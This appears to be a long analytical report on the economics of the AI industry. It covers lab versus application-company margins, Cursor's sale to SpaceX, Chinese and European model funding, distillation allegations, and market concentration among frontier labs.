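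Bornstein and colleagues also warned the labs about "graduation risk", meaning that their largest customers might build their own models once they could afford to. Harvey and Cursor both did, but the labs' revenue still grew enormously. Building a model turned out to be cheaper than the essay assumed, because a company can now start from a good open-weight model. Harvey's two months of training on about 150 chips would cost roughly $650,000 at $3 per chip-hour, not counting staff or failed attempts.

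### Falling prices and rising bills

The essay was most clearly wrong to expect that application companies' gross margins would improve as models became cheaper. In early 2023 a few companies had margins as high as 90%, but 50% to 60% was more common. Harvey's margin was still in that range at the start of 2026, but by June it was negative.

Prices for a fixed level of ability did fall as expected. In November 2022, matching the score of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, on a broad test of knowledge cost $20 per million tokens. By October 2024 it cost 7 cents, a roughly 280-fold drop, according to Stanford University's AI Index for 2025.

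Application companies' bills can rise even when token prices fall, because customers want newer models and agents use far more tokens than chatbots do. If the price per token falls by 90% and a customer uses 20 times as many tokens, the bill doubles. An application company that charges a fixed monthly fee has to absorb the increase or raise its price.

Open-weight models give application companies an alternative to the labs' closed models, as Harvey found. Open models account for about a third of the world's AI work but only about 4% of the money spent on it, according to Mozilla figures reported by Tech Policy Press. Customers therefore pay about 12 times as much per unit of work for closed models. This is partly because closed models are given harder tasks, and a company that runs an open model on its own chips may pay no model fee.

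Mozilla's figures can support either side. The labs have lost a third of the work to models that bring in very little revenue, but customers are still willing to pay far more for the rest. Application companies benefit most if they can move their work to the cheaper models. That probably depends on how serious a mistake would be, since a customer may accept a slightly worse meeting summary but not a slightly worse contract.

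Users who can choose freely also change models quickly. Weekly use of xAI's models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies, reached nearly 6 trillion tokens between August and November 2025. By April 2026 it had fallen by 90%, according to the venture investor Tunguz, as American and Chinese competitors drew users away. OpenRouter's customers chose a service that makes switching easy, so they probably switch more than most, but the fall shows that a lab can quickly lose users it reaches through someone else's product.

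### When the supplier is also a competitor

The labs now sell their own products in the markets where application companies have done best. In coding, Anthropic's Claude Code went on general sale in May 2025 and had reached a revenue run rate of more than $2.5 billion by February 2026. OpenAI sells a similar product, Codex. Anthropic launched a version of Claude for financial firms in July 2025, and both labs launched products for healthcare in January 2026.

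Anthropic also released a legal add-on for Claude early in 2026, and shares in Thomson Reuters and RELX, which sell legal databases, fell by more than a tenth in a day. The fall reflects investors' fears, not lost sales. Harvey's customers used its agents much more in the months that followed, so the add-on doesn't seem to have drawn many of them away.

Coding has been the easiest market for the labs to enter. The labs' engineers use their own coding tools every day, and a programmer can install one in minutes. A hospital has to connect software to its patient records, train its staff and satisfy its lawyers, which gives Abridge more time before the labs can compete and makes its position harder to copy.

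A lab can also refuse to sell to a company that builds on its models. In June 2025, with less than five days' notice, Anthropic cut most of the direct access to Claude for Windsurf, a coding editor that competed with Cursor. News outlets had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf's users could still use Claude in the editor by paying Anthropic directly.

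OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through in July. Google then hired Windsurf's chief executive and paid about $2.4 billion, mainly to license its technology, and Cognition bought the rest of the company. Anthropic restored Windsurf's access to its models after that sale.

Anthropic kept selling to Cursor throughout, although Cursor was a larger competitor to Claude Code. It objected to another lab owning one of its customers. An application company that stays independent may therefore be fairly safe from losing access to a lab's models. But it is worth less to a lab that wants to buy it, because the purchase could end its access to other labs' models.

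### Cursor

Anysphere launched Cursor in 2023. Sacra's *SpaceX Buys Cursor to Own Coding Stack* estimates that Cursor's annualised revenue had reached $4 billion by May 2026, the fastest growth of any subscription software company. This doesn't show whether Anysphere made a profit, because a code editor that passes most of its revenue on to model suppliers can grow very quickly without making one.

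The research firm IDC (2026) separates the model, which does the reasoning and writes the code, from the "harness", the software that plans the work, navigates a customer's code and calls other tools. Cursor was strong in the harness but relied on Anthropic and OpenAI for much of the reasoning, while their own products, Claude Code and Codex, competed with it. IDC points out that these suppliers therefore influenced Cursor's costs and the timing of its releases. Cursor also paid them more as usage grew, so its revenue could grow much faster than its gross margin.

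Cursor responded by training its own models. It released Composer 2 in March 2026 and used it alongside other companies' models, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In April it agreed to work with SpaceX, which reportedly planned to give it tens of thousands of chips to train a successor.

Cursor had millions of programmers as users and data on which suggested edits they kept. SpaceX, through xAI, had an enormous supply of chips but a model that developers were abandoning. In Teece's terms, each owned a complementary asset that the other couldn't easily build.

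SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on August 14, 2026, and confirmed it in a regulatory filing (The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*). In a blog post reported by Verdict, Cursor said it sold mainly to get access to computing, and that it could now build "stronger models that are also more economical to run".

Before the deal closed, SpaceX released two models built jointly with Cursor, Grok 4.5 in July and Grok 4.6 on August 12. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Grok 4.6 a score of 61 on its index of general ability. Contrary Research's *The Case for Cursor's Acquisition* takes this score as a sign that SpaceX has reached the frontier in coding. SpaceX couldn't compete in coding a year earlier. The index covers more than coding, and Cursor may not be the only reason for the improvement, but programmers' edits are the kind of data that a lab with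 plenty of chips might still lack.

Two weeks after the purchase, OpenAI used a clause that let it cancel its contract with Cursor if Cursor changed owners. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) set a shutoff date of November 12 and withheld future models, including the forthcoming Astra. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, and cited Elon Musk's admission under oath that xAI had broken them.

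Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that Cursor was already offering Grok 4.5 by then, so OpenAI was also supplying a direct competitor. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed, so Cursor's users had 76 days to prepare, compared with less than five for Windsurf's.

The cutoff never happened. OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived, and on December 2 the two companies announced a new agreement. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agreement includes stronger protections on how SpaceX can use OpenAI's models and their output. The editor, which SpaceX had renamed Grok Build that week, now offers all of OpenAI's GPT-6 models, including the Astra models that OpenAI had withheld in August.

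OpenAI hasn't explained the reversal beyond mentioning technical progress on safeguards. Its sales had been flat since September, so it may also have been reluctant to lose a large customer. Reuters reports that the deal will bring Astra to more developers and businesses, which suggests OpenAI values the editor as a way to reach them.

Cursor's sale is evidence for both sides. Cursor owned no frontier model, but it sold for $60 billion because it had customers and data that a lab wanted. An investor who bought in at its $2.6 billion valuation would have made about 23 times their investment before dilution. But Cursor concluded that it needed a lab's computing power to keep up with its suppliers, and it gave up its independence to get it. The sale suggests that a leading application company can make a lot of money for its investors but may struggle to stay independent of the labs in a market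 they have entered.

### Infrastructure companies

Infrastructure companies don't need to guess which lab or application will win. Bornstein and colleagues estimated that startups training their own models spent as much as 80–90% of their early funding on cloud computing, so a large share of the money invested in labs becomes infrastructure revenue. But the large cloud companies, or the labs themselves, could replace the infrastructure companies.

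Neoclouds are the most exposed because their main asset is nearly generic. An Nvidia chip does the same work wherever a customer rents it. Running a model requires little stored data besides the model itself, so customers can easily move to a cheaper supplier. Neoclouds can charge high prices while chips are scarce, but they have few ways to keep customers after the shortage ends.

The large cloud companies can usually borrow more cheaply than the neoclouds, and they already store their customers' data. Amazon and Google also design their own chips. Anthropic plans to equip some data centres itself, which could reduce what it buys from neoclouds.

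Companies that store data have a stronger position. A business with years of records in Databricks would have to move them and rebuild the software that depends on them before it could leave. Databricks can also gain whether labs or application companies earn the profits, since both need customers' data to make models useful.

Hosting companies such as Baseten depend more on whether the labs or the application companies earn the profits. They make money when customers run open-weight or specialised models, so each application company that follows Harvey in using such models is a potential customer. If customers prefer the labs' closed models, the labs and the large clouds will do most of the hosting.

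Selling to every lab also depends on staying neutral. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data for several labs. OpenAI and Google then wound down their work with Scale, probably because they didn't want a supplier part-owned by a competitor to see what data they requested. Infrastructure companies face a risk much like Windsurf's, since taking one lab's money can lose them the other labs' business.

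### What investors seem to expect

By Crunchbase's count, foundation model companies raised more in 2025 than infrastructure and AI software companies combined. This doesn't show that the labs will earn more of the profits, because they need far more capital to operate. A software company could be an excellent investment without needing $10 billion.

Valuations are better evidence, because a share price should reflect expected profits. OpenAI's and Anthropic's spring 2026 rounds valued them at a combined $1.8 trillion. Cursor and Cognition, two of the most valuable coding startups, were together worth $86 billion at their latest prices, about a twentieth as much. Investors expect the two labs to earn far more than any application startup.

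The gap almost disappears when measured against sales. SpaceX paid about 15 times Cursor's estimated annual revenue. Anthropic's valuation in May was also about 15 times the annual run rate it reached in July, and a higher multiple of its run rate in May. OpenAI has been seeking money at a valuation of 25 times its run rate. A dollar of Cursor's sales should be worth less than a dollar of Anthropic's, because Cursor pays part of it to the labs. SpaceX may have accepted the price because it expected to replace the labs' models with its own, and because it paid in shares that had just listed at a high price.

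Many investors haven't chosen between labs and applications. Thrive Capital and Andreessen Horowitz have each backed both OpenAI and Cursor, so they can profit whichever layer earns the most. Others have spread smaller amounts across thousands of application startups, which makes sense if some will do very well but nobody knows which ones.

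## Does the same pattern hold in China and Europe?

Model developers in China and Europe have raised a small fraction of what OpenAI and Anthropic have, and a smaller share of it came from venture firms. Technology companies, a hedge fund, governments and stock market investors supplied much of the rest. Some of the Chinese and European models come fairly close to the American ones in capability, so comparing the two groups partly tests whether a capable model needs tens of billions of dollars of venture capital.

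| Developer | Country | Announced funding ($ billion) | Valuation ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | about 179 since 2023 | 852 (March 2026) |
| Anthropic | United States | 141 by October 2026, then 117.6 around its listing | 1,080 (November 2026) |
| DeepSeek | China | about 23 | over 50 (June 2026) |
| Moonshot | China | over 5.5 | 50 (September 2026) |
| Mistral | France | about 6.5 | over 24 (September 2026) |

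OpenAI's total is the sum of its four largest rounds, including Amazon's conditional $35 billion. Mistral's figures use an exchange rate of $1.15 to the euro. By September 2026, Moonshot had raised less in total than the roughly $6.5 billion Anthropic spent on research computing in the first half of the year.

### Who pays for Chinese models

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 with funding from High-Flyer, the computer-driven hedge fund where he had made his money. DeepSeek took no outside money until June 2026, according to *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026), so it built V3 and R1, the two models that made it famous, without venture capital.

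DeepSeek's June round raised more than 50 billion yuan, or about $7.4 billion, at a valuation above $50 billion (Li 2026, *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise*). Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in a controlling share of the money. The internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL were the top outside backers. In October DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion more. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reports that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions joined that round. The October round equaled about a quarter of the roughly $64 billion that all startups outside the United States raised in the first quarter of 2026, according to KPMG and PitchBook.

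Moonshot's backers are more conventional. They include Alibaba, Tencent and the venture firm IDG Capital, with the delivery company Meituan and the state-owned phone operator China Mobile joining more recently, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot Files Confidential Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). Moonshot initially hoped to raise $1 billion to $2 billion in the round it closed in July 2026, but it raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $35 billion. The $45.2 billion in the headline of ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026) is in Singapore dollars.

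Chinese developers have also gone public much earlier than the American labs. Zhipu (also called Z.AI) and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, raising about $560 million and $620 million respectively. Zhipu was worth roughly $7 billion at its listing price and about $80 billion by June (Dina (2026), in *Moonshot AI seeks $30bn valuation, 7x jump in six months*). Moonshot has filed to raise $3 billion in Hong Kong and is considering Shanghai as well. Ruberry (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing*, attributes this to Moonshot's need for cash and the long queue of companies waiting to list in Hong Kong.

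Moonshot had to replace its overseas holding company with a Chinese one before it could file for a Hong Kong IPO, because regulators had changed the rules (Osawa, *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*). Foreign venture funds have usually invested in Chinese startups through such overseas companies, so the change probably makes Chinese developers more dependent on domestic money.

Alibaba funds its Qwen models from its own profits, as Google does for Gemini. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. That is more than twice what DeepSeek has raised. Venture data includes none of this spending.

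### How far behind are they?

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models. Artificial Analysis's index combines nine tests of coding, office work, science and general knowledge.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic (US) | Closed | 65 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | Open | 46 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta (US) | Closed | 44 |
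| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek (China) | Open | 33 |
| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu (China) | Open | 32 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines (US) | Open | 31 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral (France) | Open | 26 |
| Beam 1.0 | Reflection (US) | Open | 18 |

The two closed models' scores come from separate pages that Artificial Analysis published the same month, after switching to the current, harder version of the index.

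A gap of 19 points looks much wider than the gaps earlier in the year. In April the best open-weight models trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by 6 points, 54 to 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). In July Kimi K3 trailed the leader, Claude Opus 5, by 4 points, 57 to 61 (Artificial Analysis (2026)). Artificial Analysis then replaced several tests with harder ones. Some of the widening must come from the new tests, on which weaker models lose more points, and some from Anthropic's newer models, but the scores alone don't show how much each contributed.

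Measuring the gap in time avoids part of this problem. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* counts the months between each new leading open-weight model and the first closed model to perform as well. The lag was 3.4 months in mid-2026 and has ranged from 2.2 to 9.8 months. These figures use the older index, so they probably make the open models look a little better than they are. Even so, the best open-weight model has trailed throughout, and in 2026 it has usually been Chinese.

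### The distillation dispute

Distillation means collecting a strong model's answers and training another model on them. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because a developer pays for an expensive answer once and can use it many times.

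In a joint advisory on September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies allege that the six companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly hid behind networks of resellers and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, in breach of the American companies' terms of use. The agencies call distillation the core of the six companies' development strategy. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones.

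Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when American officials raised it in July. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also narrowed the gap. American technology companies don't fully share Washington's position either. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes an open letter in which they urged governments not to confuse legitimate distillation with unlawful extraction.

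There is good evidence that Chinese developers distil American models, but much less on how far this explains their progress. The agencies infer distillation's importance from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Even 10 billion tokens would be less than 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek pretrained V3. Distillation could still matter at that volume, because developers mostly use it in later training, where a few thousand good examples can change a model's behaviour.

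Some of the agencies' details also conflict with the models' release dates. They list Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in August and September 2025. The agencies may mean later updates of R1 and V3, but then very few models on their list could have been used to train the originals. DeepSeek's researchers have said that R1 was not trained on reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, though V3's training data included web pages with some AI-written text.

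The agencies make a more specific allegation against Moonshot, saying it extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had said much the same in July, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, also from DeepLearning.AI.

The agencies advise American labs to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. If labs do this effectively and Chinese models then fall further behind, that would be better evidence than any count of tokens. It would still be hard to interpret, because Washington announced tighter limits on chip sales to China in November, which could also slow Chinese developers.

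### What the low Chinese cost figures leave out

DeepSeek reported that V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, which would cost $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking reportedly cost $4.6 million (*Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models*). According to DeepSeek's technical report, its figure covers only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. Such experiments probably use most of Anthropic's research computing.

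The cost figures also leave out what an American lab spent to produce any answers that a Chinese developer copied. A developer buying 10 billion tokens at $25 per million would pay $250,000, but the answers are worth copying only because the lab's investors have already paid billions of dollars for research. The agencies call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading for this reason. If they are right about the scale of distillation, the Chinese figures show the cost of catching up with an existing frontier model, and a developer with no stronger model to query would have to spend more. Nobody has published a credible estimate of how much more.

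Prominent American developers also now build products on Chinese open models, as Hsiao (2026) points out in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*. For example, Harvey's model is built on Moonshot's Kimi K3, so Moonshot's investors paid for most of the training behind it.

Cheaper methods are also part of the explanation. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has 552 billion parameters but uses only 16 billion of them for each token, which greatly reduces the computing it needs. American labs can lower their costs with the same design, so it need not give Chinese developers an advantage.

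However a lab trains its models, it still has to pay to serve customers. Demand for Kimi K3 strained Moonshot's computing capacity within weeks of the model's release. Moonshot has been negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google to host the model in return for a share of the revenue, which would shift much of the serving cost to the cloud companies. DeepSeek raised $23 billion in two rounds within about five months, which suggests that it also expects to need far more capital than its early training costs implied.

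### Mistral and Europe

Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, is Europe's best-funded developer of general-purpose models.

| Date | Raised (€ million) | Lead investor | Valuation (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 105 | Lightspeed | 0.24 |
| December 2023 | 385 | Andreessen Horowitz | about 1.9 |
| June 2024 | 600, including 132 of loans | General Catalyst | 5.8 |
| September 2025 | 1,700 | ASML | 11.7 |
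| September 2026 | 3,000 | Samsung | over 21 |

American venture firms led Mistral's first three funding rounds, and industrial companies led the last two. Public money has also become more important. The European Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund co-led the 2026 round (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*). Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* also lists Luxembourg and the French state investment bank Bpifrance among the investors, alongside Nvidia.

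Mistral calls its latest round, of about $3.5 billion, the largest ever for a European technology company. The round was only about 2% of the $159 billion that Crunchbase counted in startup funding worldwide that quarter.

These investors may be betting mainly on demand for a non-foreign supplier rather than on Mistral reaching the frontier. Mistral sells open-weight models and computing to companies and governments that don't want to depend on a foreign supplier or send it their data. It names Airbus and HSBC among more than 125 large customers. A model a year behind could still serve many of them well, so the company could do good business without ever leading the index.

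Mistral is technically weak for the amount it has raised, though. Before September 2026 it had raised about €2.7 billion ($3.1 billion) in equity. Moonshot had raised about $2 billion before the round that followed K3, and its current model scores 46 to Mistral's 26. Distillation might account for part of the difference. But American developers have also spent large sums without catching up. Reflection raised $2 billion in October 2025, and its model scores 18.

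Other large European rounds have gone to labs and infrastructure companies. In 2026, the British lab Ineffable Intelligence raised at least $1 billion, and the British infrastructure company Nscale raised $2.4 billion. Application rounds have been much smaller. Lovable, a Swedish company whose software builds apps from written instructions, raised $330 million in December 2025. ElevenLabs, which has offices in London and New York, raised $500 million two months later.

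Mistral's latest round and Ineffable's total at least $4.5 billion, more than five times the combined total of the two application rounds. That resembles the American pattern on a far smaller scale. But these four well-known rounds don't show how European venture capital is divided overall, because they leave out hundreds of small application startups. ElevenLabs also trains its own models, and databases may count it as American.

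### Is concentrated venture capital necessary?

DeepSeek's early models and Alibaba's Qwen are evidence that AI developers don't necessarily need venture capital. In each case, one wealthy company paid for nearly everything and could fund years of research without outside investors. These examples therefore don't show that a developer can do without concentrated funding, and few countries have many companies that could provide it.

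The Chinese results are also weaker evidence about the funding needed to lead than about the funding needed to follow closely. K3 came within four points of the best model on about $2 billion of funding, so it is hard to argue that only a company with $100 billion can get close. But a follower can learn from the leader's published methods and from its model's answers. No Chinese or European developer has yet led the index, so there is no example of anyone leading it cheaply.

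The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of a shortage of money from those of a shortage of chips. DeepSeek has now raised more than ten times what Moonshot had raised when it released K3, so it is the best available test of what more capital can do in China. If DeepSeek still trails in a year, either export controls or its smaller budget could be the reason.

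## Does concentrated funding weaken competition between labs?

Concentrated funding can weaken competition by leaving customers with few companies to buy from and keeping new ones out, but it can also strengthen competition by letting startups challenge a company as rich as Google. The net effect depends partly on how many frontier labs the market can support, a question economists examined in 2023, before most of the money arrived.

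### Why there may be room for only a few labs

Vipra and Korinek argued in 2023 that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one company can serve it more cheaply than several. Their main reason is the high fixed cost of development. A lab that spends $5 billion on a model has to recover $5,000 from each of a million customers, but only $50 from each of 100 million, and serving one more customer costs little by comparison. Two labs that each spend $5 billion on similar models also duplicate work, so a single producer would waste the least, though it could raise its prices.

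One model can check code, plan a holiday and draft a contract, which lets a lab spread the cost of developing it over many industries. Latecomers struggle because chips are scarce, the best researchers already work for the leading labs, and those labs have stopped publishing how their best models work.

User feedback can also add to a leader's advantage. Economists say a market "tips" when a small lead grows this way until one company has nearly all the users. Vipra and Korinek thought the effect was minor in 2023 compared with the advantages of scale. Later events suggest they were right, because OpenAI had by far the most users that year and still lost its lead among businesses.

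Vipra and Korinek expected one or a few leaders, with intense competition among the models behind them. Fourteen months later, their revised paper, *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), described a much more open market. Sixteen labs had passed the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard where users vote for the better of two answers, and the top model would beat the fourth-ranked one only about 58% of the time. Prices barely covered running costs, which is close to Bertrand competition, where companies selling the same thing undercut each other until nobody earns a margin. Korinek and Vipra still expected scale to push the market towards concentration later.

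### Why a larger market may not bring more labs

*Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), by the economist John Sutton, explains why the number of companies in a market often doesn't rise as sales grow. Fixed costs alone shouldn't keep the number of labs small for long, because higher sales let more companies recover the same fixed cost.

A sunk cost is money that a company can't get back if it leaves the market. Sutton calls a sunk cost exogenous if technology determines it, as with the price of the smallest workable factory. Endogenous sunk costs are ones that companies choose, such as advertising and research, because customers prefer a better or better-known product. When the market grows, a better product earns more, so companies spend more on quality, and the higher cost keeps newcomers out.

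Suppose customers spend a fixed total on AI models and several equally good labs share it. In a standard model of competition, each lab earns the total divided by the square of the number of labs, before paying its fixed cost. New labs enter until those earnings just cover that cost.

| Customers' total spending | Labs, if the fixed cost stays at $1 billion | Fixed cost per lab, if labs compete on quality | Labs, if they compete on quality |
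|---|---|---|---|
| $9 billion | 3 | $1 billion | 3 |
| $36 billion | 6 | $4 billion | 3 |
| $144 billion | 12 | $16 billion | 3 |

The last two columns assume that making a model 10% better costs 29% more and that customers will pay 10% more for it. In the $36 billion market, three labs that each spend $1 billion on their models earn $4 billion each before that cost, leaving a profit of $3 billion. A lab that spends another $0.29 billion to make its model 10% better raises its earnings to about $5.1 billion, because customers move to it. Its competitors have to follow, and the race continues until each lab spends $4 billion, when another 10% would cost $1.16 billion and bring in only $1.06 billion. A fourth lab with an equally good model would earn $2.25 billion, far less than the $4 billion it would have to spend.

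This sets a minimum level of concentration, and the actual level can be higher. *Testing for Endogenous Sunk Costs in the Retail Industry* (Román, 2010) found the pattern in Chile. As the market grew, concentration fell in trades where companies had little reason to compete through sunk spending, but not among supermarkets, which advertise more. The study supports the mechanism, but groceries are too different from AI for it to be evidence about the number of labs.

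AI fits the theory fairly well. In *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, Menlo Ventures, a venture firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimates that businesses' spending on using AI grew about 100-fold, from $1.7 billion a year in 2023 to $176.8 billion by September 2026. In the example above, that growth would have produced ten times as many labs if the fixed cost had stayed constant. Instead, the share of this spending that went to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rose from 50% to 69% in the last year. Anthropic's compute spending rose 41-fold, from $433 million in 2023 to an annual pace of about $18 billion in the first half of 2026.

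Customers also pay for quality. In Menlo's data, open-weight models handled 19% of the tokens businesses used but received only 4% of the money. The argument fits less well when a lab improves its answers by letting the model work longer on each one. That adds to running costs, which customers pay for only when they use the model, so it doesn't shut out newcomers in the same way.

If Sutton's account is right, customers' willingness to pay for the best model leads to both large spending and a small number of labs. The huge funding rounds are then mostly a result of that demand, and spreading the same money over more labs would have produced more labs that fell behind.

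### Who leads depends on who is counting

Menlo has the longest series on business customers. The last column gives the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, calculated only from the shares Menlo reports for named companies, so the true value is slightly higher.

| Menlo's estimate | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Index, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 50% | 12% | – | – |
| 2024 | 34% | 24% | – | – |
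| Mid-2025 | 25% | 32% | 20% | 2,130 |
| Late 2025 | 27% | 40% | 21% | 2,770 |
| September 2026 | 31% | 55% | 9% | 4,067 |

The first two rows come from the 2024 report, as quoted in Willison (2024), and the third comes from Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025). The last two rows measure spending on direct access to models, while the mid-2025 row measures usage, so small changes between rows mean little. OpenAI's loss of half its share in about 18 months is large enough to matter, and it suggests that OpenAI was not an entrenched leader. But the market has since become much more concentrated, with a concentration index more than twice the US threshold for a highly concentrated market.

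Andreessen Horowitz's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* found that OpenAI had about 56% of large companies' spending on models around the end of 2025, when Menlo's survey put Anthropic ahead. Each survey favours the lab its publisher owns shares in, OpenAI for Andreessen Horowitz and Anthropic for Menlo, though the two also asked different companies about different kinds of spending.

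Of 162 companies surveyed in August 2026, 33% named OpenAI's platform as their main one for building agents, 24% named Google's and 11% named Anthropic's (Marshall, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, 2026). A month later, VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) reported that 68% of companies used Google for AI in production and 41% used OpenAI. The Google figure covers Google Cloud as well as Gemini, so it includes customers who rent Google's computers to run other companies' models.

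Ramp, which issues company cards and pays bills for American businesses, measures AI adoption by its customers' payments. Its *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* reports that 35.8% of customers paid OpenAI in October 2025 and 14.3% paid Anthropic. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in April 2026, by 34.4% to 32.3%, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). By October 2026, 44.8% paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI (Kharazian, 2026, in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*).

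These figures measure how many businesses pay a lab, not how much they pay, and Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from the companies in his data. Ramp's customers are also mostly American, and the count may miss companies that buy Claude through a cloud company's marketplace, where Anthropic makes a large part of its sales. In October, token spending on Anthropic grew by 0.5% in Ramp's data while Anthropic's own revenue run rate rose by about 14%, so the data evidently miss most of what drives Anthropic's sales.

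OpenAI has been stronger in the consumer market. According to Korinek and Vipra, ChatGPT accounted for 39% of all spending on generative AI at the end of 2023, and Microsoft's products, built on OpenAI's models, accounted for another 30%. A year later, they found that OpenAI was still well ahead in users, although its competitors' models had become about as good.

High shares alone don't prove market power, the ability to keep prices high without losing customers. *Artificial Intelligence: Supply-Chain Chokepoints and the Reach of Industrial Policy* (2026) cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration can also rise because the more efficient companies are winning. Prices and customers' behaviour are better evidence of market power.

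### Prices have fallen, but margins haven't vanished

The average price that businesses on Ramp paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 by the end of the summer, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. Kharazian found that prices fell another 21% in the month before his November report. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that the average price on its developer service fell by 84% between early January and late November, while customers bought 52 times as many tokens and spent 8.4 times as much.

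The 84% fall in the average price overstates how hard the labs competed on price, because an average can fall without any lab cutting its prices. Agents, which sent 79% of OpenRouter's tokens in November, reread the same text repeatedly, and a stored token costs about an eighth as much as a new one. Customers also moved to cheaper models, with open-weight models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rising from 31% to 78% in a year. The labs did still compete on price. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced a series of cuts in the late summer.

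Closed models still cost far more than open ones, averaging $0.70 per million tokens compared with $0.13, according to 岳 (2026) in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, a Chinese report on Menlo's findings.

Anthropic's accounts also suggest that the near-zero margins of 2024 are gone, at least for the leader. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was almost seven times what it spent on running models for customers, while the three equal labs in the example above would charge only 1.5 times their running cost. The difference may be partly because Anthropic records some running costs elsewhere and partly because customers don't see the labs' models as interchangeable. Research and staff costs used up all of Anthropic's margin. This fits Sutton's theory, which predicts that labs will spend high margins on competing in quality and keep little profit.

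### Customers add a lab more often than they drop one

At least 28.6% of the businesses in Ramp's October data paid both OpenAI and Anthropic, which is at least half of those that paid for any AI. The two labs' shares add up to 85.4%, but only 56.8% of businesses paid for AI, so the difference is the minimum overlap. In *Anthropic's breakout month*, Kharazian put the overlap at 16% earlier in 2026, up from 8% a year before.

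He thought the overlap might exist because companies were using different models for different work, such as one for engineers and another for the sales team, or because they were trying out a second lab before choosing one. In the second case the overlap would shrink, but it has grown.

Between October 2025 and October 2026, the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by 30.5 percentage points, while the share paying for any AI rose by only 12, so most of Anthropic's new customers probably already paid another AI provider. OpenAI's share also rose, by almost 5 points. Anthropic therefore seems to have won its lead largely by selling to businesses that also kept paying OpenAI. A company that pays two labs can move work between them in days, which limits what either can charge.

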